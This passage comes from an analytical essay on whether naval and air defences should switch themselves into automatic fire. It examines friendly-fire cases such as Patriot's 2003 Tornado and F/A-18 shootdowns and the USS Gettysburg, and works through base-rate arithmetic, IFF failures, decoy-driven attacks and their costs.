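The results suggest that some delays blamed on human slowness come from poor displays. But eight teams in a simulator is a small test, and Morrison and colleagues do not report how many seconds the display saved or whether it reduced wrongful engagements. A navy also has to pay for the equipment and train people to use it. Better displays don't help when there is too little time for any person to decide, or when nobody is watching. On the Stark, the weapons control officer's position was vacant as the attack began.

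Turning the ship can bring more weapons to bear, and automatic fire may be useless without it. The Stark would have had to turn about 60 degrees to be broadside to the missiles. At an illustrative rate of two degrees a second, that would have taken 30 seconds, and about two minutes passed between the first launch and the first hit. But a ship seen from the side is usually a larger radar target. Turning also fails when the missile is too close, and the Hanit had less than a minute from launch to impact.

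Jammers confuse a missile's radar, and chaff gives it a false target. On the Stark, chaff launchers that were already armed could have produced a full cloud within seconds, and the Naval Institute thought this might have worked even very late in the attack. But chaff runs out, and neither method works against every kind of guidance. A missile that misses its target can also hit another ship. In the attack on the Hanit, one missile flew over the warship and hit a Cambodian-registered merchant ship, which sank.

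Self-switching suits decoys much better than guns. A false trigger wastes some chaff and may reveal the ship's position, but it does not shoot down an airliner. Because *C* is low, self-switching can be worthwhile even if *f* is fairly high. A navy could let the system launch decoys by itself and leave the decision to fire to the crew.

Hardening a ship through stronger construction, firefighting equipment and damage-control training reduces the loss from a hit, even when every sensor has failed. It also costs money, takes up space and adds weight. By late 1987 the US Navy had begun fitting about 300 ships with new fire-protection and survivability systems. The Stark's crew saved their ship, but they used up the breathing-apparatus canisters in the rear of the ship within about four hours, even though the Stark carried 331 canisters and its allowance was 108. Hardening does least for people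 close to the impact, and most of the Stark's dead were in one sleeping compartment.

### Is advance permission also a delegation?

A defender of self-switching can reply that a captain who enables automatic mode at 18:00 has also let a machine decide whether to fire. The captain does not know what the system will fire at, or whether it will fire at all. If that is acceptable, objecting to a machine that also chooses when to enter automatic mode may seem arbitrary.

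The reply is right about engagement authority, since no person approves the shot in any of the three designs. But a captain who enables automatic mode has judged whether an attack is likely and who else is nearby. The captain also chooses which directions and weapons the permission covers, checks that the sensors and weapons are working, and decides when the danger has passed and automatic mode should end.

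People can get these judgements wrong. On the Hanit, concern for friendly aircraft was sensible, but the navy had misjudged the missile threat. But a person can use information that the ship's sensors don't provide, such as an intelligence report or a change in the airline schedule.

Whoever approves a trigger also judges these matters, but perhaps months earlier and for a whole fleet. The designs therefore differ in how recent and how local the human judgement is. A captain who turns on automatic mode and leaves it on for a six-month deployment exercises little more judgement than the official who approved a trigger for the fleet.

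If a captain checks the air traffic and then enables the trigger for a single night, only for missiles from one direction, there is almost no difference between the system making the switch and people making it earlier, as with the rules that an Aegis commander puts in force.

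## How reliably can a system recognise the attack that triggers it?

Premise 4 assumes that software can tell a missile from everything else in the sky, and even a captain who enables a trigger for a single night depends on this. The task takes four judgements: whether an object is there, what type of object it is, whose it is, and whether it is attacking. A crew or a computer can get three right and still be wrong about the fourth. The Stark's crew detected the fighter and knew it was Iraqi, but misjudged what its pilot was about to do.

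| Judgement | Usual evidence | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar echoes, heat | Interference produces a track with no object behind it |
| Type | Speed, height, changes of course, strength of the echo | A descending jet follows a path typical of a missile |
| Identity | Coded radio replies, flight plans, position reports | A friendly aircraft's transponder fails |
| Intent | Course, radar lock-on, response to warnings | A pilot on the way home flies straight at the defender |

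A trigger based on speed and range repeatedly measures only an object's position, and software calculates speed, course and distance from those measurements. The system then infers the object's type and intent from its movement, which is reliable only to the extent that missiles move differently from other objects. Few harmless objects move like a hypersonic glider, but a fighter returning low over the sea is easy to confuse with a subsonic missile, as the Israeli navy found in the attack on the Hanit.

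Movement is even weaker evidence of whose an object is. Armed forces check this with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an object is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either.

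### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a trigger recognises 99 percent of hostile missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. If there are 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, only about one in five of its alarms will be real. If friendly flights and missiles are equally common, about 99.9 percent of its alarms will be real.

The general formula is:

*p* = *d* / (*d* + *qr*)

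- *p* is the chance that an alarm is correct, as in the earlier comparison between a person and a machine.
- *d* is the share of real attacks that the trigger recognises.
- *q* is the share of harmless objects that set it off.
- *r* is the number of harmless objects for each hostile one.

| Friendly flights per missile (*r*) | False-alarm rate (*q*) | Alarms that are real (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
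| 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 0.001% | 96% |

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, used the 4,000-to-1 ratio to describe the position of Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based air and missile defence system, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio closer to 4,600 to 1. Even this understates the opportunities for error, because there were some 60 batteries and each could observe the same aircraft many times. The Board thought the number of possible observations ran into the millions.

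Patriot did far better than the trigger in the example. It shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But it engaged nine missiles, so two of its eleven engagements were wrong, and the odds of a correct engagement were only 4.5 to 1. If there were no time for a human decision, automatic fire at those odds would be worthwhile only if engaging the wrong target were less than 4.5 times as bad as missing a missile. People took part in these engagements, so the odds describe Patriot and its crews together.

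The airliner example needed more than 100 correct alarms for every false one. With 4,000 friendly flights per missile, the trigger could mistake no more than about one friendly flight in 400,000 for a missile. To be 95 percent confident of this, testers would need about 1.2 million flights without a false alarm, roughly thirty times the number of sorties in the 2003 war. They can use simulators instead, but the result depends on how well the simulated aircraft, equipment faults and interference match the real ones.

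Reliable detection is also hard to prove. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, while the U.S. Army counted all nine as successes. Even nine successes in nine engagements are compatible with a true success rate of only 72 percent, at the same confidence level.

A commander can do more about *r* than about *q*. Closing the airspace reduces the number of harmless objects, and so does limiting the trigger to directions from which no friendly aircraft should come. The Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason. It also accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design like Patriot's. In these attacks *r* is lower, so a larger share of the alarms is real.

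Several missiles rising from enemy territory within a minute would be much stronger evidence of an attack than one unidentified track, which suggests using a trigger that responds to a raid rather than a single object. However, defenders also send up more of their own aircraft during a raid, so even when a system correctly recognises an attack, some of the approaching objects may be friendly.

### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

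In 2003 Patriot had the job of stopping ballistic missiles and no assigned role against aircraft. Batteries could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a battery in Kuwait mistook a British bomber for one of these on the night of March 22:

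1. The Tornado, returning from a mission over Iraq, began its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base. It was at about 18,000 feet.
2. Patriot's computer compared its flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The path matched, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them.
3. The battery challenged the track by IFF and received no reply.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

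The classification rule was very broad because its designers had based it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the designers should have based it on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A narrower rule would have reduced *q*, at the risk of missing a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

Two identification checks failed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

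A person approved this shot, but that approval was not an independent check on the machine's classification. The person had little to go on except the machine's label and the missing reply, and the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Its exercises had concentrated on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within existing procedures and rules. Investigators found no negligence. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The crew therefore followed rules that were inadequate. This is a serious problem for self-switching, because a trigger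 consists entirely of rules that somebody wrote earlier.

The inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, and both sides can use this finding. Critics can say that haste killed the airmen. A defender of automatic fire can reply that people had to start early because they are slow, whereas a machine could hold fire until the last useful second and use all the evidence that arrives in the meantime. That is a good reply only if the system's designers make it wait, because a trigger that fires as soon as a track meets its criteria would have shot down the Tornado sooner.

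The second victim was Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the Patriot system classified his F/A-18 fighter as an attacking ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, Patriot units had been keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once. The officer's order removed the last barrier to firing, but the officer was responding to the same false track that would have triggered a system that switches itself on.

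Waiting might have helped with the Tornado but perhaps not here, because the missile on the screen did not exist. The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but still recommended more operator oversight and control, along with new software, displays and training.

### A real attack and the wrong target

A system can recognise an attack correctly and still fire at the wrong object. In February 1991, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the American battleship USS Missouri. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* reports that flares and chaff confused the missile and that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down.

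The frigate USS Jarrett was nearby with its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode. According to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the gun locked on to the Missouri's chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the battleship, two to three miles away, but injured nobody. Volunteers edit Military Wiki, so these details need some caution. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the missile was out of range, so the Jarrett did not fire on it. Both accounts can be true, since the gun could have fired at the chaff instead.

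If the wiki is right, a perfect alarm would not have prevented the accident, because an attack was under way and it was reasonable to have Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun then targeted a decoy. Automatic decoys, recommended in the cost comparison as a safer use of self-switching, must therefore not set off another ship's guns.

Phalanx also hit a friendly aircraft during a 1996 exercise. An American A-6 was towing a target banner for a Japanese destroyer, but the ship's crew mistakenly locked the gun on to the aircraft, which it then tracked and hit. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the banner's material reflected radar well and the sky was clear.

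### People also misidentify targets

The Patriot cases count against the view, held by some opponents of autonomous weapons, that targets are easy to recognise in the air. Ramos (2026), for example, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* for human judgement in ground combat but describes the sky as structured and predictable, which he says makes telling objects apart "straightforward". He also describes how human judgement failed in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated an enemy position, but he authorised fire at the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded.

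It is fair to compare a trigger with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. When a person has made one, whether a machine would have done better depends on where the mistake began.

#### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending toward the ship when it was climbing. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

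The Pentagon's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the climb correctly, so this human error supports automation more strongly than the others here. A trigger that used the recorded height would have relied on better information than the captain had, and one that responded only to sea-skimming missiles would have ignored an aircraft above 13,000 feet.

Automated cues may still have contributed. An operator associated the airliner with a military IFF code that probably came from another aircraft at the airport. The system also changed the airliner's track number, and the old number later belonged to a different aircraft, which may explain some of the confusion about height. A trigger set for any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not respond to warnings would probably also have fired on the airliner.

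#### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On January 8, 2020, Iranian forces shot down an airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iranian investigators reported that the crew of a mobile air defence unit had failed to realign its radar after moving the unit, which left an error of 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but the error made it appear to be approaching from another direction. They said the operator could not reach the command centre and fired two missiles without permission. Canada's government has disputed parts of that account.

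If the Iranian account is correct, automatic fire would not have helped, since the trigger would have used the same false direction. Software that compared the unit's tracks with the positions of known airliners might have helped, by warning that every track was out of place by the same angle. The operator also fired without the required permission. A machine could strictly enforce that requirement, but a self-switching system is designed to fire without such permission.

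#### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One interceptor brought down the first fighter after its crew ejected. The other interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second fighter. The Gettysburg's crew believed that both aircraft were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

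The Houthis had answered an American strike with real missiles and drones that night, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. A helicopter landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft was malfunctioning. The ship's IFF was faulty too, but the crew wrongly believed that it and Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, were working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that the Gettysburg's observers thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

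These failures make it hard to accept the statement in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) that no mechanical failures contributed. In its own summary, the U.S. Navy cites a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Investigators also judged the captain's decision wrong given the information available to him.

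Both explanations matter for self-switching. A better-trained crew might have asked why two "missiles" were flying toward a carrier at about the time its aircraft were due back. A trigger would have received the same unknown tracks and the same missing IFF replies, but it would not have checked for returning aircraft unless a designer had thought to include that check. But software could have detected that IFF was malfunctioning and alerted the crew, who did not know.

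People were also slow to correct the mistake. The second shot came within about a minute of the first, and a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The crew had also targeted a third fighter but did not shoot at it. An automatic system might have fired at that one too, depending on how its designers limited the number of engagements.

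#### Kuwait, 2026

The confirmed friendly-fire shootdown in the 2026 Gulf fighting also took place during an attack. On March 2, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members survived. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) identified the attacker as a Kuwaiti F/A-18, which is a piloted aircraft. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) had earlier attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might suggest ground batteries.

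Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a possible explanation from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared three F-15s hostile when the jets appeared on radar, and one pilot then fired three missiles at them. It is not known whether software suggested the hostile label. If it did, the pilot's judgement may have added as little as the Patriot crew's approval had in 2003. If people assigned the label, a system that checked IFF might have done better, provided IFF was working.

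By October 5, 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 81 American aircraft as lost or damaged in operations against Iran and attributed only these three to friendly fire. The list covers only American aircraft and may change, so it does not give a complete friendly-fire rate for the war.

These cases do not show whether people or machines make more mistakes. Investigators study shootdowns, but they rarely count how often an officer looked at a suspicious track and correctly held fire. Without that count, nobody can estimate *b*, the chance that a person approves a false alarm. The cases are better evidence about what causes mistakes. Aegis gave the Vincennes crew access to the aircraft's correct altitude, but the crews in Tehran and on the Gettysburg received bad sensor data, which automating the decision would not have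 corrected.

### Can machine learning recognise targets better?

Patriot's anti-radiation criteria and Phalanx's library are rules and patterns that designers stored in advance. Machine-learning software finds its own patterns in labelled examples. It could combine small differences in speed, turning and radar echo that would be hard to express in a rule, and might distinguish a descending Tornado from a missile more reliably than Patriot did.

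A measured error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the trigger with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate meets an unfamiliar kind of interference or a new type of drone, and the rate rises to 1 percent. With 4,000 friendly flights per missile, the share of alarms that are real falls from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. An adversary may create unfamiliar conditions deliberately, but a change in the weather, a software update or an ally's new aircraft could also create them.

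A single accuracy figure can hide how many of a system's alarms are false. Suppose developers test a system on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, and it recognises 99.9 percent of the missiles and 99.1 percent of the aircraft. They can truthfully report an accuracy of 99.5 percent. But if the system encountered 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, it would raise 36 false alarms for every correct one.

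A more informative test would leave whole conditions out of training, such as one region, one type of missile or one kind of jamming, and then measure detection and false alarms only on those. Randomly dividing recordings into training and test sets is easier, but two recordings of the same flight may end up in different sets, making the system look better at unfamiliar cases than it is. Armed forces rarely publish such results for weapons in service, so outsiders cannot check how much a learned system would improve on Patriot's rules.

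Ramos reports that former Google chief Eric Schmidt and other prominent figures treat AI's weaknesses in war as temporary problems that more data and computing power can solve. Ramos disagrees because he thinks some judgements depend on understanding rather than data. In air defence, each side is partly right. More recordings should help software tell a jet from a missile. They help much less with intent, because an Iraqi fighter flying past the Stark and one about to attack it could have produced nearly identical radar tracks until the last minutes.

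Designers can also have the software leave an unfamiliar object unclassified, so that the system warns the crew instead of switching itself to automatic fire. This would prevent some wrongful engagements, but it would also leave the ship without its automatic backup against a new missile, which may be the weapon most likely to surprise the crew.

### Would better identification signals solve the problem?

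Defenders of automatic fire can reply that these failures came from poor equipment. If several sensors share their data (sensor fusion) and every friendly aircraft identifies itself, the system can filter out nearly all harmless tracks.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) can greatly reduce the share of alarms that are false. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, and 99 percent of friendly aircraft answer an IFF challenge while no missile does. Only 40 friendly flights per missile would then stay silent. If the trigger mistakes one in 1,000 of those for a missile, about 96 percent of its alarms will be real, compared with 20 percent without IFF. With a reply rate of 99.8 percent, there would be more than 100 correct alarms for every false one.

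But this calculation assumes that each aircraft's transponder fails independently. A fault in the defender's own equipment makes every friendly aircraft appear silent at once, and something close to this happened on the Gettysburg. Such a fault returns the ratio to 4,000 to 1, even though the same aircraft are in the sky, and the share of correct alarms falls back to 20 percent.

Independent failures also coincide eventually. In a war with 41,000 sorties, if aircraft do not answer IFF on 1 percent of sorties and resemble a missile on one in 1,000, both problems would be expected to occur together on about 0.4 sorties. A case like the Tornado's would therefore be unsurprising even with IFF this reliable.

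Real equipment has performed worse than this. In 2005 the Defense Science Board wrote that encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed the problem. It found that communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". The Pentagon then planned to replace Patriot by about 2015 with a successor that had wider radar coverage and better connections. The Board expected the transition to be difficult and advised keeping Patriot robust in the meantime. The Pentagon later decided not to buy the successor.

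Almost two decades after the Board reported, the Gettysburg's IFF display sometimes showed outdated information or failed to match the tracks from the fleet's shared sensor network. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. These repairs may prevent another failure like the Gettysburg's, but given this history, there is little reason to approve a self-switching weapon on the promise of better identification.

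Fusion can also spread an error. If one ship labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and shares the label, three others may appear to confirm it when they are only repeating it. Sensors provide separate evidence only if each contributes its own measurement. A second radar can confirm an object's height and speed, but it cannot determine whose object it is.

A safer trigger would treat a missing IFF reply as evidence only while the equipment is shown to be working. The system could keep challenging aircraft already identified, and if they stopped replying, it would warn the crew and disable the shift to automatic fire. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, this check might have protected the returning fighters, but it would also have left the ship without automatic backup while the Houthis were firing missiles at the strike group.

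## Can an adversary set off the automatic mode on purpose?

When an airliner flies like a missile, it is by accident, so testers can estimate from past traffic how often this will happen. But an opponent who knows the trigger can send something that meets its condition at any time, so the rate of false triggers depends partly on what the opponent decides.

The formula for the share of correct alarms needs one more term:

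*p* = *d* / (*d* + *qr* + *s*)

Here *s* is the number of staged approaches that set off the trigger for each real attack. With 4,000 friendly flights per missile and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent, about 96 percent of alarms were correct. If the opponent stages one approach for every real attack, that share falls to 49 percent. With ten, it falls to 9 percent, even though the software and friendly traffic have not changed. Testing on ordinary flights would not reveal the problem, because nobody on those flights is trying to set off the trigger.

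Opponents do learn such rules. The militants who sent drones along American landing corridors used that knowledge to avoid fire. Someone staging an attack would use the same kind of knowledge to provoke fire.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, lists spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty restricting these weapons. The directive also requires a new review if the expected countermeasures change substantially. But it exempts some local defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from senior review, and a gun that switches itself to automatic mode might well be one of them.

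### What an opponent could gain

An opponent might stage an attack to make the defender use up interceptors, reveal its radars, shoot down the wrong aircraft, or appear to have fired first. Attackers have achieved the first two in several wars. An allegation comes close to the third, and the fourth is conjecture.

The best-known case of tricking an enemy into revealing its radars is from June 1982, when Syria had 19 anti-aircraft missile batteries in and around Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israel planned to attack them with missiles that home in on radar signals, so it first sent in drones to get the Syrians to switch on their radars. They did, and Israeli jets fired. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) reports that Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours without losing an aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* puts the number destroyed at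 15 and adds that the details remain classified.

Deception was only part of the plan. Israeli drones had tracked every battery that morning, earlier flights had tested the radars' frequencies, and aircrews had practised for months against dummy sites. The Syrians also ordered their own fighters to land as the attack began. The Israeli commander, David Ivry, thought they wanted a zone where they could shoot at anything that flew. Clearing the air of friendly aircraft is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it also gave the Syrians less reason to question what was approaching.

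India may have used a similar method in its four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. DefStrat, an Indian defence publication, relays reports that target drones imitating fighter jets led Pakistani batteries to switch on their radars, which Indian drones and cruise missiles then attacked. The Week's *Inside India's SEAD mission* (2025) makes a similar claim. Layton writes more cautiously in *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* that India "probably" used Banshee target drones as decoys, and notes that active disinformation made the conflict hard to understand at the time. In the Embassy of India, Rabat's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025), an Indian officer says that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones in one night, possibly to test India's air defences and gather intelligence.

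Decoys can also exhaust a defence's ammunition. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, the US-led coalition launched dozens of decoy missiles at Iraq's air defences in 1991, and Iraqi batteries quickly ran down their stocks firing salvos at them. Coalition aircraft followed close behind the decoys. The site is a weak source for the details, but Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that jamming, decoys and attacks threw Iraq's air defences into confusion.

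Russia now uses decoys against Ukraine on a much larger scale. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), by the British air-power researcher Justin Bronk, describes several massed strikes a week, which generally begin with hundreds of attack drones and decoys. The most common decoy is the Gerbera, a cheap foam drone that resembles the Shahed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* says the main purpose of decoys is to distract and exhaust air defences. Of the 5,131 drones that Russia launched in December 2025, 38 percent, or roughly 1,950, were decoys, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

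An attacker can exhaust a defence without deceiving it, because a trigger that correctly identifies every drone will still fire missiles at them. RUSI reports that constant attacks by real Ukrainian drones are straining Russia's stocks of short-range missiles.

The allegation about shooting down the wrong aircraft also comes from India. At the same briefing, the officer accused Pakistan of using airliners as a shield by leaving its airspace open during a drone and missile attack, and credited the Indian Air Force with restraint. This is one side's account of the other's motives, and even if it is true, a shield is meant to keep the defender from firing, which is the opposite of a staged trigger. An attacker might still gain either way, since the defender must hold back or risk killing civilians. There is no confirmed case in these wars of an attacker luring a defender into shooting down an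 airliner.

They also don't include a confirmed case of an opponent setting off an automatic weapon to make its owner look like the aggressor. An opponent could try this with an unarmed drone over disputed waters, for example, but its success would depend on the politics at the time.

### What self-switching adds

People controlled most of these defences. Syrian crews switched on their radars, and many of Ukraine's air defence teams still aim machine guns by hand. The cases therefore show that deception helps an attacker, but not that machines are easier to deceive than people.

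One weakness of a self-switching weapon is that it is predictable. Two captains, or the same captain on two nights, may respond differently to the same approaching aircraft. A fixed trigger responds the same way to the same sensor readings every time, so an opponent can learn from each reaction and each failure to react.

A successful deception is also easier to repeat against an automatic trigger than against human crews. Suppose a navy has 20 ships and a particular staged approach would deceive one crew in ten. An opponent who tries it on every ship will deceive about two crews, without knowing in advance which two. Now suppose all 20 ships have the same trigger, and the approach has a one-in-ten chance of setting it off. The average is still two ships, but the approach will work on either all 20 or none, and the opponent can find out which by trying it on one. If it works, it will keep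 working until the navy changes the trigger. The difference is smaller in practice, because crews with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

The third weakness is that an automatic trigger leaves operators no time to suspect a trick. Ahmad (2026), a researcher at a Pakistani air-power institute, claims that Pakistan at first deliberately held fire on Indian drones to avoid revealing its air defences. By this account, it set out decoy radars, waited for the drones to exhaust themselves, and then shot them down with guns at low altitude. The account is partisan, and Layton reports that India did strike several Pakistani air defence sites. But the tactic is plausible, and a simple range trigger would have ruled it out by firing on any hostile drone that was close and not already engaged. A designer could add a rule for holding fire, but the opponent could learn that rule too.

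Suspicion can also be fatal, as at Tower 22 and on the Hanit, where people dismissed real threats. An automatic trigger would not fail in this way.

### What a decoy costs the defender

A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed-136 costs $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. If Russia sent 62 Shaheds at $60,000 each and 38 decoys at $2,500 each, the raid would cost about $3.8 million, including only $95,000 for the decoys.

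The defender's cost depends on what it fires. The prices in this table are assumptions:

| Defender's weapon | Cost per target | Cost of engaging the 38 decoys | Cost of engaging all 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor missile | $1,000,000 | $38 million | $100 million |
| Two interceptor drones | $10,000 | $380,000 | $1 million |

For every dollar Russia spends on decoys, the defender spends $400 if it uses missiles and $4 if it uses interceptor drones. With the drones, it also spends much less on the whole raid than Russia does.

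These ratios can mislead because they leave out the damage a drone might do. If each Shahed that gets through would do $5 million of damage, firing a missile at an unidentified drone prevents $3.1 million of damage on average (62 percent of $5 million). That justifies firing a $1 million missile, even though more than a third of the missiles are wasted.

Running out of interceptors is the greater danger. A battery with 40 interceptors that fires at whatever arrives first would fire about 15 of them at decoys, and ballistic missiles may follow. Ukraine's only effective defences against those are Patriot and the European SAMP/T system. RUSI reports that Patriot interceptors are scarce worldwide after the fighting with Iran. More money would not solve this quickly, since recent pledges to Ukraine will not deliver interceptors for years, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine needs help against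 Russian missiles now. What more can allies do?* (2026).

Ukraine has responded by using cheaper weapons against cheap targets. Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026) reported the Ukrainian air force's claim that interceptor drones accounted for about 30 percent of the drones destroyed. F-16 pilots have shot down well over 2,500 Shahed-type drones and decoys, using cannon and small rockets where they can to save missiles, but these flights wear out the aircraft faster than Ukraine can sustain. Russia has adapted by using more jet-powered Shaheds, which are too fast for the existing interceptor drones, according to a Ukrainian drone maker cited in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026).

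For a self-switching system, it therefore matters a great deal which weapon the trigger releases. A trigger that fires Patriot missiles at any approaching drone would make it easy for an adversary to exhaust the missile supply, whereas one limited to guns would mostly waste gun ammunition. It also matters how much it costs to imitate the threat that sets off the trigger. A foam drone can pass for a Shahed because both are slow and look alike. A decoy for a ballistic missile must fly like one, which costs far more, unless the adversary can create a false track electronically.

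### A sensitive, strict or secret trigger

A simple game shows why no fixed setting is safe. The navy chooses between a sensitive trigger, which responds to weak signs of an attack, and a strict one, which needs strong signs. The opponent chooses between staging an attack and making a real one with a missile that gives few of the expected signs. The numbers are invented and represent the navy's losses:

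| Navy's choice | Staged attack | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive trigger | 40 | 10 |
| Strict trigger | 0 | 60 |

If the opponent knows that the trigger is sensitive, it will fake an attack and the navy will lose 40. If it knows that the trigger is strict, it will attack for real and the navy will lose 60.

The navy does better if the opponent can't predict the trigger's setting. Suppose the navy picks the setting at random each day, with a two-thirds chance of making it sensitive. Its expected loss is then 26.7 from a staged attack (two-thirds of 40) and also 26.7 from a real one (two-thirds of 10 plus one-third of 60), so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over the other. That loss is a third lower than with the sensitive trigger alone, and no other mixture does better on these numbers.

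The game leaves out what the opponent risks. In peacetime, an opponent risks much less by sending a decoy toward a warship than by firing a missile at it, so staged attacks are likely to be much more common than real ones, and a strict trigger makes more sense. Once a war has begun, real attacks are more likely and a sensitive trigger becomes more attractive. Someone at the scene therefore still has to judge which situation the ship is in.

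Secrecy also has drawbacks. Allied pilots who don't know how to approach a ship safely may meet the trigger condition by accident, but much of what they need to know would also help an opponent, and telling them makes the secret harder to keep. Secrecy also limits who can test the trigger, so flaws may go unnoticed until an opponent finds them. Varying the trigger may make it harder to approve. Under Directive 3000.09, a substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review, so the navy would probably have to get a whole range of settings approved in advance.

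### Can better design prevent staged attacks?

Supporters of automatic fire can reply that software may be better than people at telling decoys from armed drones. If software correctly identified 90 percent of the decoys in the example raid but mistook 5 percent of the Shaheds for decoys, the defender would save about 34 interceptors and let about three Shaheds through. That could be worthwhile when few interceptors are left.

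But some decoys carry explosives, a Ukrainian air force spokesman said in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. United24 Media reports that Russia has also used the Gerbera decoy for electronic intelligence and as an attack drone. A larger version carries a 25-kilogram warhead, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. If defenders begin to ignore anything that looks like a Gerbera, Russia has more reason to arm it. Even software that identified a drone's type perfectly would not reveal what the drone carries.

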